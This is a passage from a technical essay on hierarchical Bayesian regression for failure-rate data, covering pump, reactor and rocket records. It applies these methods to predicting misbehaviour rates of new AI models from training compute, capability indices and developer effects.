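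The estimated time coefficients are −0.43 for continuous pumps (standard error 0.75) and 0.61 for intermittent ones (standard error 0.38). The negative coefficient would mean that a continuous pump has fewer total failures the longer it runs. It is negative mainly because pump 6 had the most failures of the four continuous pumps in the shortest time. Both 95% intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with a constant failure rate, and the extra coefficients may be fitting noise.

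They also change the apparent effect of the covariate. At 11.7 thousand hours, the point where SAS centres the time variable, the fitted model gives a typical continuous pump 19 failures and a typical intermittent pump six, although the intermittent pumps had the higher observed rate. No continuous pump ran for less than 31 thousand hours, so the figure of 19 is extrapolated from a poorly estimated line. The standard error of the difference between the intercepts is larger than the difference itself, so the analyst can at least see that the difference is uncertain.

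The estimate of τ is 0.73, lower than Dukic's 0.95, but its 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 1.5. SAS notes that the standard errors are roughly half as large as the uncertainties in Draper's Bayesian fit. SAS says this is probably because the Bayesian calculation allows for uncertainty in the residual spread, whereas the likelihood calculation uses a single value for it.

A poor fit may also mean that the assumed population distribution has the wrong form. Nelder (1994), in *A Reanalysis of the Pump-Failure Data*, found that the estimated pump effects did not look like a sample from a single gamma distribution. Splitting the pumps into two subgroups gave an adequate fit. To use such subgroups for forecasting, an analyst has to define them by something known before a pump runs. Pumps 1 to 4 have rates below 0.12 and the rest have rates above 0.57, but an analyst who split the pumps at that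 gap could not predict which group a new pump would belong to.

### Priors and sampling

A full Bayesian fit puts prior distributions on the coefficients and the residual spread. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, observes that effects on a log or logit scale are almost always smaller than 10 when the covariates are binary or scaled to a standard deviation of 1. That limit is very loose, because a coefficient of 10 multiplies the failure rate by about 22,000. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 is tighter and still allows fifty-fold effects in either direction.

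The prior for τ needs more care, because a small pool contains little information about it. The data can never rule out τ = 0, since Poisson noise could always explain some of the differences between units, so a prior that concentrates probability near zero can dominate the result. Gelman shows this with eight schools that ran coaching programmes for a university entrance test. With a uniform prior, the data support any spread between schools up to about 20 points. A popular "noninformative" prior, the inverse-gamma with both parameters set to 1, largely confines the spread to between 0.5 and 5 points, and that range comes from the prior.

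Gelman recommends a uniform prior on τ for most problems. With fewer than about five units, that prior tends to overestimate τ, so Gelman prefers a half-t prior, such as the half-Cauchy, which is the positive half of a heavy-tailed bell curve. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a later post on Gelman's blog, favours a half-normal prior with scale 1. On log failure rates, this puts about two thirds of the prior probability below τ = 1. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports simulations in which half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread in most settings, while inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

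Covariates make the shortage of units worse. *Rgbp* (Tak, Kelly and Morris, 2016) describes a software package that uses flat priors on the coefficients and the residual variance. For data with normal errors, these priors give a usable answer only if there are at least three more units than coefficients. A regression with an intercept, training compute and indicators for three developers has five coefficients, so it would need at least eight AI models, and even eight would give a very imprecise estimate of τ. With fewer models, the analyst would need informative priors.

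No simple formula exists for the full posterior distribution, so analysts draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. For the gamma model, the procedure can run as follows:

1. Start from a guess at α and the coefficients.
2. Draw a rate for each unit from its gamma posterior, given that guess.
3. Draw new values of α and the coefficients, given those rates.
4. Repeat the two draws thousands of times and discard the early rounds.
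5. For a new unit, take each retained set of α and coefficients, compute μ from the unit's covariates, and draw a rate from Gamma(α, α/μ).

The rates from the last step form the predictive distribution. It accounts for the differences between units and for the uncertainty in the coefficients and in α, which plug-in estimates omit. Mamba's *Pumps*, a software tutorial, applies sampling to the Farley pumps without the covariate. According to *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, reactor analysts formerly relied on two-stage and empirical Bayes methods because computers and software were limited. Free sampling programs now quickly solve problems that were intractable a decade before.

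### Failures on demand

For pumps that must start on demand, or AI models that answer requests, the count is binomial and the regression uses a logit link:

$$y_i \mid p_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i), \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = b_0 + b_1 x_{i1} + \dots + b_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The logit, the logarithm of the odds, keeps every predicted probability between zero and one. For rare failures it is nearly the same as the log link. At 40 failures per 100,000 replies, the log odds and the log rate differ by 0.0004, so a coefficient means almost the same thing in either model.

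Tak and colleagues use a beta distribution in place of the residual ε. If the regression predicts a failure probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, then

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(r q_i,\; r(1 - q_i)), \qquad E[p_i \mid y_i] = \frac{r q_i + y_i}{r + n_i}$$

The number *r* acts as a count of imaginary demands, a share of which failed at the predicted rate. Suppose *r* is 10,000 and the regression predicts 20 failures per 100,000 replies for an AI model. If the model then fails six times in 10,000 replies, its estimate is (2 + 6)/20,000, or 40 per 100,000, halfway between the predicted 20 and the observed 60.

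When failure rates span a wide range, a constant *r* means the beta version assumes that safer models scatter far more widely around the line in relative terms. The standard deviation of the true probability, relative to *q*<sub>i</sub>, is about 1/√(*rq*<sub>i</sub>). With *r* at 10,000, that is 71% for a model with a predicted rate of 20 per 100,000 and 224% for a model with a predicted rate of 2 per 100,000. An analyst who has judged the log residuals exchangeable can express that judgement with the logit version and a normal residual, but not with the beta version.

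Units without failures cause another problem. Tak and colleagues prove that the beta-binomial model with flat priors has a proper posterior distribution only if at least two units have both failures and successes, and those units alone differ enough in their covariates to determine all the coefficients. The analyst will need informative priors or longer tests for a kind of misbehaviour that most AI models never showed in testing.

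AI evaluators have begun to use regressions of this kind. At the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a general framework for analysing AI test results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical regressions gave less biased estimates on question-answering benchmarks than methods that ignore how the data are grouped. On a benchmark for AI agents, they gave the most stable estimates of the methods compared. Those comparisons concern AI models that evaluators have already tested. The paper also reports that evaluators still rarely use hierarchical regressions.

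### Units far from the line

Normal, gamma and Student-t residuals differ mainly in how they treat a unit that is far from the regression line. For the normal case, Gaver gives an approximation that makes the pull of the line easy to see. If *m*<sub>i</sub> is the value of the linear predictor, then

$$\log \hat\lambda_i \approx \frac{y_i \log(y_i/t_i) + m_i/\tau^2}{y_i + 1/\tau^2}$$

The unit's own log rate gets a weight equal to its number of failures, and the regression line gets a weight of 1/τ². With Dukic's τ of 0.95, the line counts for about as much as 1.1 observed failures. Pump 7, with one failure, ends up about halfway between its own log rate and the line, while pump 10, with 22, hardly moves. If τ were 0.5, the line would be worth four failures. (For a unit with no failures, Gaver substitutes a third of a failure, because zero has no logarithm.)

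This weight is the same however far the unit is from the line, but with a Student-t residual it falls with distance. In Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh's version, the weight 1/τ² is multiplied by (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *d*²), where *d* is the distance from the line in units of τ and *n* sets how heavy the tails are. With *n* = 5, the factor is 1.2 for a unit on the line and 0.43 for a unit 3τ away. The model therefore moves the estimate for a very unusual unit only slightly toward the line.

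Gaver's 1985 report applies a similar long-tailed model, without covariates, to 254 systems aboard a Navy ship. In one year, 178 systems had no failures and one had 11. A nearly log-normal population distribution lowers the estimated rate for that system from 11 to 8.6 failures a year, while the long-tailed distribution lowers it only to 10.2.

Gaver also simulated 200 data sets of 15 units each from a long-tailed population. For the middle unit, shrinkage cut the mean squared error by about a third, from 0.030 to 0.019 or 0.020. For the unit with the lowest true rate, shrinkage more than doubled the error, from 0.007 to 0.019 with a nearly log-normal model and to 0.016 with the long-tailed one. Partial pooling improves the typical estimate but worsens the estimates for units that really are exceptional, and the long-tailed model only slightly reduces that added error.

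With 15 units, the average estimate of τ² in these simulations was 0.17 or 0.18 when the true value was 0.25. This result matters more for a forecast, because an analyst who used such an estimate would give a new unit too narrow a range. In a further simulation with 45 units, the estimates were no longer too low.

On real data the choice of residual made less difference. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh fitted all three forms to failures of aircraft air-conditioning, losses of feedwater at nuclear plants and the Farley pumps. The estimates mostly agreed, except for some units with very low rates, and they concluded that the convenient gamma form may be relatively harmless. Gaver, Jacobs and O'Muircheartaigh (1990), in *Regression analysis of hierarchical poisson-like event rate data*, added covariates and compared how well the gamma and log-Student-t populations predict future failure rates. Their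 simulations tentatively suggest that a gamma model adapts well even when the data come from the long-tailed log-Student-t population. They recommend the gamma model particularly where the extra computation would be a burden, though it rarely is today.

Models that give similar estimates for existing units can still give different forecasts for a new one. When a unit has had many failures, its own record largely determines its estimate, so the assumed tail matters little. A new unit has no record, so the tail of its predictive distribution comes directly from the assumption. With τ = 0.5, one new unit in a hundred will exceed 3.2 times its regression value if the residuals are normal, or 6.5 times if they follow Student's t with four degrees of freedom and the same scale. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh doubt that scanty data could determine how heavy the tails are, so the analyst has to choose,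 and should report the forecast under more than one choice. The log-Student-t form also has no finite mean, because its rare extreme rates are so large. An analyst who uses it can forecast a median and percentiles for a new unit, but not an expected number of failures.

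## Covariates in reactor and rocket records

Reactor engineers often use covariates to choose which records to combine. *ZEDB Data Base* (Becker, Camarinopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes this process in the German database, which covers about 18,200 components at 21 plants and lists each component's technical attributes, such as its design and operating parameters. An analyst selects the components that share certain attributes, picks a type of failure (a valve that fails to open, for instance) and fits a two-stage model to the plants' records. As the analyst makes the groups more specific, they come to have too little data, and a quarter of the ZEDB groups had no failures.

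### Testing whether plants share a rate

Plants with similar equipment can still have different failure rates, so analysts test for differences before they treat the records as one. The NRC's handbook on parameter estimation describes a chi-square test for this. If all *m* plants had the same rate, a plant with exposure *t*<sub>i</sub> should have *e*<sub>i</sub> failures, and the test adds up how far the actual counts *y*<sub>i</sub> depart from that:

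$$e_i = t_i \, \frac{\sum_j y_j}{\sum_j t_j}, \qquad X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(y_i - e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

When the rates are equal, *X*² averages about *m* − 1. A much larger value is evidence that they differ.

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, ran such a test on US reactor components, including motor-driven pumps. From 1998 to 2000 the pumps had 55 failures in 9.3 million running hours, or 5.9 per million hours. One plant had five failures where the common rate predicts one, which alone adds 16 to *X*². The test firmly rejected a common rate. (An average plant had only about half an expected failure, so the standard chi-square tables are rough here, and simulating the distribution of *X*² would be safer.)

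Wrongly assuming a common failure rate makes the reported range too narrow. Becker and colleagues give the example of generator transformers, which failed nine times in 4.8 million hours. With a common rate, the 90% range is 1.1 to 3.1 failures per million hours, and two of the 15 plants fall outside it, though they expected at most one. The two-stage model gives a range of 0.3 to 5.7. The means are nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.2.

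The opposite mistake is to conclude that two groups are alike because a test found no difference between them. *Analysis of Failure Rate Data with Compound Models* (Shultis, Eckhoff and colleagues, 1982), a simulation study for the NRC, drew samples of ten components from two gamma populations and simulated 10,000 hours of operation for each component. In one baseline population, with α = 1.5, the mean rate was 75 failures per million hours, so ten components averaged seven or eight failures in total. A likelihood ratio test then compared how well one shared population and two separate ones explained the data. For the test to detect the difference half the time, the second population's mean rate had to be 2.7 to 4.3 times the first's, depending on how the analyst estimated the gamma parameters.

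The figure of 2.7 makes the test look better than it is. It comes from maximum likelihood, which often failed to produce an estimate. In one setting it produced one for only 41 of 250 data sets, and the study left the others out of its calculation. But the study also used a stricter threshold than necessary, so the true detection rates are somewhat higher than reported.

Longer records would help only up to a point. Components within each population vary so much that, even if the analyst knew all twenty true rates exactly, the two means would have to differ by a factor of about two for a test to have an even chance of detecting the difference. A test with ten components on each side will therefore often miss a yes-or-no covariate that doubles the failure rate, an effect large enough to matter in practice. It seems better to keep a plausible covariate in the regression with a wide interval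 than to drop it because a test found nothing.

### Pump failures from 2001 to 2015

Gribok and colleagues also checked how well pooling predicts. They estimated each plant's failure rate from the 1998–2000 data by nine methods, then compared the estimates with the plant's observed rate over the next 15 years. Gribok and colleagues list the pump records of five plants in their slides:

| Plant | Failures, 1998–2000 | Failures per million hours, 1998–2000 | Failures per million hours, 2001–2015 |
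|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 94 | 5 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| 95 | 3 | 21.5 | 4.9 |

For four of the five plants, the industry average of 5.9 was a far better forecast than the plant's own record. Plant 3 is the exception, but only because the comparison treats its later rate of zero as its true rate, and no pump has a true failure rate of zero. The three plants with high early rates had mostly been unlucky.

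Across all five kinds of component, three methods had the smallest errors, sometimes about half those of the plants' own records. They were a form of partial pooling that does not assume a gamma population; the James–Stein estimator, which moves every plant's estimate part of the way towards the average; and, to the researchers' surprise, the industry average itself. The plants did differ, as the chi-square test had indicated, but three years of data were too little to show by how much. The methods that fitted a gamma population ranked in the middle, along with the plants' own records.

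Pooling did not help every plant. The best partial-pooling method did worse than the plant's own record at 33 of 99 plants for pumps and at 3 of 22 for chillers. Gribok and colleagues say that the harm can be particularly severe at a plant with an unusually high failure rate, and that nobody can tell in advance which plants pooling will hurt.

From 2001 to 2015 the pumps had 168 failures in 50.3 million hours, or 3.3 per million hours, 43% below the earlier rate. Pooling data within 1998–2000 could not have predicted this improvement, so the analyst needs a covariate for time to allow for it.

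### Trends over time

The usual trend model is the regression from the previous section with the year as its covariate, so the failure rate changes by a constant percentage each year. According to *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, US data suggest that failure rates are falling for several important components, so the constant-rate model is invalid for them. Analysts normally plot the data before fitting a trend. Idaho National Laboratory's *Overview and Reference* describes charts with a separate estimate for each year. Each estimate starts from a weak prior centred on the average for all the years.

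The pump figures show how projecting a trend forward can go wrong. The midpoints of the two periods are nine years apart, so if the decline was steady, it was about 6% a year. Continuing it to 2030 gives 0.8 failures per million hours, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.9 if Poisson noise is the only source of error. But the rate may instead have dropped once, around 2001, and stayed level. A single drop fits the two totals equally well and gives 3.3 for 2030, far outside the interval. Annual counts would help to distinguish a steady decline from a single drop, but a decline that was steady until 2015 could still have stopped in 2016.

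The prediction for a new plant also depends on whether pumps improved with calendar time or with plant age. If they improved because the whole industry adopted better maintenance, a plant that opens in 2030 will start with the lower failure rate. If they improved because each plant's staff learned to run their own equipment, the new plant will start with the high failure rate of a young plant. A plant's age is the current year minus the year it opened, so if the existing plants all opened at the same time, their records fit both explanations. Even if they opened at different times, a regression cannot separate linear effects of age, calendar year and opening year, since any two of them determine the third.

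Age can raise a failure rate through wear or lower it through experience. Becker and colleagues report that a study of emergency diesel generators in German plants found almost no ageing. The analysts had to collect extra data on when parts had been renewed, because an old generator with new parts may be no more worn than a young one.

Economists studied how experience affects reactor reliability when the industry was young (Joskow and Rozanski, 1977, *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability*). *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester and McCabe, 1993) compared the United States with France. It found that having several types of reactor and relatively few sites with more than one unit substantially reduced the operating performance of US reactors. Experience apparently carries over best between reactors that share a design or a site.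 An industry's total operating years are therefore a poor covariate for any single plant, and a regression should allow plants of one design to resemble each other more than they resemble other plants.

Data on severe accidents are much scarcer. *Learning Curve Estimation Techniques for Nuclear Industry* fits learning models to nine core damage accidents. It estimates that the probability of a plant having a serious flaw fell from 0.1 to 0.01 during the industry's developmental phase. Depending on the model, learning is tied to past accidents, the number of plants or total operating years. All three can only increase, so nine accidents give little help in choosing between them. They would still lead to different forecasts if the industry stopped building plants and kept running the old ones.

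### Rockets that have never flown

A new rocket resembles a new AI model more closely than a new pump does. It is a whole system with only a few dozen predecessors, most from a handful of developers, and is designed to differ from all of them. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre for space programmes, bases its launch predictions on more than 800 US and European missions. It names reliability growth, the improvement from finding and correcting defects, as one of the most significant factors. Rocket families with more experience behind them are more reliable.

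A guide from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells analysts to account for the outcomes of all previous flights and for changes to the vehicle. These instructions are in tension, because every change makes the earlier flights less relevant.

Johnson, Moosman and Cotter (2005), in *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems*, use the manufacturer's experience as the covariate. Their hierarchical regression has a "quality" index that separates experienced manufacturers from inexperienced ones, but only for a vehicle's first few launches. After that the model pools the two groups, assuming that the inexperienced manufacturers have caught up. With suitable informative priors, it reproduces the growth in reliability from launch to launch. A covariate's effect can therefore depend on how long a unit has been in use, which a regression with one fixed coefficient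 would miss. Johnson, Moosman and Cotter present their launch estimates only to illustrate the method.

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, instead restrict the pool to US developers with at least five successful launches, and to the first two flights of each new or substantially modified rocket since 1980. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or 1 in 10, with a 90% interval from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. The interval is for the average rocket, and Cross and Vesely note that it leaves out differences between individual programmes. It also assumes that all the flights are independent, although the pool includes nine configurations of the Atlas 5.

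Next they adjust for design. Each failure had a cause in one type of component, so they divide the failures of each type by the number flown. If a rocket has *n*<sub>j</sub> components of type *j*, each with failure probability *q*<sub>j</sub>, and any one failure loses the mission, then

$$1 - p = \prod_j (1 - q_j)^{n_j}$$

The logarithm of this formula is a linear predictor, with the component counts as covariates. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket the calculation is:

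| Component | Failures / number flown | Number on the new rocket | Chance of causing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 / 151 | 1 | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Solid rocket motors | 1 / 161 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Fairing separation | 3 / 149 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Steering of the engines | 1 / 512 | 7 | 1.4% |

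The total is 13.4%, higher than the average of 10% because this rocket has more engines than most. Each coefficient is estimated from at most three failures, so its relative error is 58% or more. The formula is also risky to use outside the range of the data. The 151 flights averaged 1.3 liquid engines in the first stage. For a rocket with 30, the formula gives a 26% chance of failure from those engines alone, but its designers would probably make sure it could keep flying after losing an engine.

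Cross and Vesely then estimate that, if the rocket flies without failures, its risk falls from 13.4% before the first flight to 7.0% after one flight and 1.3% after ten. These numbers match the beta-binomial formula from the previous section with *r* at about 1.1, so the whole historical record counts for about as much as one flight of the new rocket. By the same formula, a rocket that failed on its first flight would have a 55% chance of failing on its second. That seems too pessimistic if the developer finds and repairs the fault. The formula describes what an analyst learns about an unchanged rocket, so it doesn't account for reliability growth, in which the rocket itself changes.

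Analysts can also give a rocket credit for flights it has not made. A test programme that finds and corrects every hidden defect counts as ten successful flights, which would cut the first-flight estimate tenfold. In the worked example, solid motors, upper-stage engines and some steering equipment that have already flown on other rockets get five flights of credit, and the new parts get none. This lowers the estimate from 13.4% to 9.0%. Credit for parts that have flown is based on some data, but credit for testing is largely a judgement, and a developer has an interest in making it generous.

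Ordinary risk assessments have historically predicted far fewer early failures than occurred. Cross and Vesely say this is because the assessments describe a mature rocket, from which testing and flight have already removed many design, quality-control and installation errors. A first flight can be ten times as likely to fail as a later flight of the same rocket. To bridge the gap, they mix the two estimates:

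$$p = (1 - f)\,p_0 + f\,p_\varepsilon$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability for the mature component, *p*<sub>ε</sub> is the early-flight probability, and *f* falls from 1 to 0 as the component earns credit. An upper-stage engine with five flights of credit has *f* = 0.12 and an early-flight probability of 2.0%. If the mature probability were 0.1%, the combined probability would be 0.33%, and nearly three quarters of that would come from the early-flight term.

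### Reactor designs that have never operated

A new type of reactor also has no record as a whole, but many of its parts do. A sodium-cooled reactor needs circuit breakers, batteries and diesel generators much like those in existing plants. But it also needs sodium pumps, and nearly all commercial experience is with pumps that move water. An analyst can therefore carry over the data component by component, according to how similar the equipment and its working conditions are.

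Becker and colleagues propose the generic ZEDB results as a starting point for a new plant with no data of its own. The database covers more than 75% of the mechanical and electrical components in risk assessments of water-cooled reactors. The remaining components need another source, and so do many of those that never failed, because one new failure would greatly change their estimates. For those, Becker and colleagues recommend a prior from other databases.

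For the transformers, the two-stage model's 90% range extends a factor of 4.1 above and below its centre, compared with 1.7 for a model in which all plants share one rate. Reactor analysts call this factor the *error factor*. If failure rates are log-normally distributed across plants, an error factor of 4.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.86 in the log failure rate.

That spread applies to another plant of a familiar design. For an unfamiliar design, the analyst can add Gelman's extra variance for differences between designs. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for those differences, the same guess as in the coolant-loop example, the total standard deviation becomes √(0.86² + 0.5²), or about 1.0, and the error factor rises to 5.2. The transformer range then runs from 0.3 to 7.5 failures per million hours. The increase is small because the plants already varied so much. For a component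 whose rate hardly varies between existing plants, almost the whole range would come from the guess. The extra variance doesn't change the median, so if new reactor designs have early faults as new rockets do, the analyst has to raise the median as well.

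## Describing an AI model by compute, developer and training method

An analyst can look up failure records for the pumps and breakers in an unfamiliar reactor, but an AI model has no separate parts of that kind. The analyst therefore has to describe the whole model by properties known before release. The main candidates are training compute, capability, developer and training method, and each has to be expressed as a number for the regression.

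### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use a common approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

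The regression uses the logarithm of compute because models in one pool can differ in compute by a factor of a thousand, and without the logarithm the few largest would almost determine the slope. With base-10 logarithms, a coefficient of −0.4 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the typical failure rate by e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 0.67. A straight line on this scale has some precedent, since a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power of compute, but misbehaviour may not follow the same pattern.

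Many developers publish neither *N* nor *D*. The research organisation Epoch AI fills many of the gaps in its database of models. According to *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI takes compute from publications where possible, and otherwise estimates it from the model's architecture and data or from the training hardware and duration. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* noted in September 2026 that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. Failure rates often matter most for closed models, especially recent ones, and an Epoch AI staff member says compute data are much scarcer for these.

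The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed achieved in training. Epoch AI assumes a share of 0.15 to 0.35 for the main training run, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour when it has to work from a budget. If a developer reveals only that the run cost $5 million on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, these assumptions give estimates from 0.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a range of nearly a factor of five.

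Errors like these flatten the regression line. If log<sub>10</sub> compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the pool, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, the fitted slope will average 80% of the true slope (0.5² / (0.5² + 0.25²)). A Bayesian analyst can avoid this by treating each model's true compute as unknown and using the estimate's published interval as the prior for it.

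### Why equal compute gives unequal capability

Models from different developers would not be comparable even if their compute were known exactly. Ruan and colleagues showed this using about 100 public models. Their main analysis covers 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models built the same way at several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined each model's scores on standard tests in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and programming into a few weighted averages. The first, a measure of general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores.

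Within a family, general capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. For model *m* in family *f*, with capability *S*, the relationship is

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The slope θ<sub>f</sub> and intercept ν<sub>f</sub> differ between families, so some recipes yield more capability than others from the same compute. The lines accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family, but the families average fewer than four models each, and a line with two free parameters will usually fit three or four steadily rising points well. The evidence that each family follows a straight line is therefore weaker than the evidence that families differ.

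Some of the differences arise because researchers keep finding better architectures, training data and procedures, so a later model tends to get more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's capability index, estimates the rate of this algorithmic improvement, and its results are consistent with earlier work. If efficiency doubled every year, a hypothetical rate, a 2026 model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would match a 2023 model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but a regression on compute alone would predict that the newer model is much weaker.

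If the analyst adds release date as a second covariate, a dozen models may not be enough to separate its effect from that of compute, because developers have increased compute from year to year. Reactor analysts have the same problem separating the effects of plant age and calendar year.

### A capability index

The other option is to measure capability directly. A single benchmark isn't useful for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale.

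The index rests on item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. In the standard form of the theory, a model with capability *c* has an expected score on a benchmark of

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c - d)}}$$

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that point. If *d* is 140 and *a* is 0.1, models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 50%, 73% and 88%. The fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the recorded scores. It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models' scores link their benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for example, has an index value of about 142 at its medium reasoning setting. It scored 78% on a mock version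 of a US mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

An index value is an estimate, and its error flattens the slope just as errors in compute do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates in November 2026. This should make it easier to account for that error in a regression.

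The size of a step on the scale is partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A linear term in the regression assumes that ten points have the same effect on the log failure rate everywhere on the scale. Stretching the top of the scale would keep the models in the same order, but it would make a straight-line relationship curved and change the forecast for a model above the range of the earlier ones.

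Failures in one kind of work may depend more on skill at that work than on general capability. Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does better on mathematics than its general score suggests. The software index seems the more natural covariate for failures by coding agents. But Epoch rescales these indices to match the general one, so they cannot show whether coding skill has grown faster than general capability.

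Capability is usually the better choice for a pool that spans several developers and years, because it doesn't require developers to disclose compute and it already reflects algorithmic progress. Compute is more useful before training, when a planned model has no benchmark scores, and for a developer with exact figures for its own models. If the regression includes both, the compute coefficient measures how failure rate varies with compute among models of equal capability, and few pools contain enough models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute to estimate it.

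### Family effects as draws from a population

Ruan and colleagues gave every family its own line. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that this takes too many coefficients and predicts poorly. They had 285 models from 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, so separate lines were out of the question. They treated the family differences as draws from a common population, as the pump model treated the residuals. For model *i* in family *l*,

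$$\theta_i = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top} x_i, \qquad \alpha_l \sim \text{Normal}(0, \Sigma)$$

θ<sub>i</sub> is a list of the model's skills, which nobody observes directly, and α<sub>l</sub> is the part that all models in the family share. The covariates *x*<sub>i</sub> are the logarithm of the number of parameters, the logarithm of the number of training tokens, and the product of the two. The skills then determine the score *Y*<sub>ij</sub> on each benchmark *j*, which follows a beta distribution with mean

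$$E[Y_{ij}] = \gamma_j + \frac{1 - \gamma_j}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_j^{\top} \theta_i + b_j)}}$$

The constant γ<sub>j</sub> is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 with four answer options. The weights λ<sub>j</sub> describe how much benchmark *j* depends on each skill, and *b*<sub>j</sub> describes how easy the benchmark is. (These λs are not failure rates.) Twelve benchmarks gave four skills, with these slopes:

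| Skill | Slope on log parameters | Slope on log training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, so a regression on log compute forces log parameters and log tokens to have the same slope. For mathematics, increasing the data helped nearly twice as much as increasing the parameters by the same proportion, while for common sense, increasing the parameters helped more. Two models with equal compute can therefore have rather different skills, even within one family.

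Cai and colleagues scale each skill so that the standard deviation between families is 1. In their fit, mathematical skill rises by 1 when compute grows about fivefold, if parameters and tokens grow in the same proportion and we ignore the small product term. A family one standard deviation better than average at mathematics therefore has an advantage equivalent to about five times the compute. A regression on compute without a term for family or developer would leave all of this advantage in the residuals.

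To test the predictions, Cai and colleagues left out larger models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2. Nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score. Most intervals were narrow, but those for two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, were wide. The training data included smaller models from the same family as each test model, so the fit already had information about its α<sub>l</sub>. The test provides little evidence about predictions for a model whose family is absent from the training data. The interval for such a model would have to cover the whole spread between families.

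A fine-tuned version counts as a separate family from its base model in this data set because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. The chat version of the Yi 1.5 models, for instance, was clearly better than the base version at following instructions and about the same at everything else. Cai and colleagues do not include slopes that differ between families or covariates for post-training, and leave both to future work. A regression for failure rates probably needs both, since developers do most of their training against misbehaviour during post-training.

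### The equation with a developer effect

For failure rates, the log failure rate takes the place of the skill and the developer takes the place of the family. Let *c*<sub>i</sub> be model *i*'s capability index minus the pool's average, in units of ten points, and let *j* be its developer. Then

$$\log \lambda_i = b_0 + u_j + (b_1 + v_j)\, c_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

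$$\begin{pmatrix} u_j \\ v_j \end{pmatrix} \sim \text{Normal}\left( \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_u^2 & \rho\,\sigma_u \sigma_v \\ \rho\,\sigma_u \sigma_v & \sigma_v^2 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

The intercept effect *u*<sub>j</sub> raises or lowers the log failure rate of all the developer's models. The slope effect *v*<sub>j</sub> changes how that rate varies as the developer's models become more capable. The developer effect is their combined contribution, *u*<sub>j</sub> + *v*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub>. If the average index were not subtracted, *u*<sub>j</sub> would describe a model with an index of zero, far below any in the pool.

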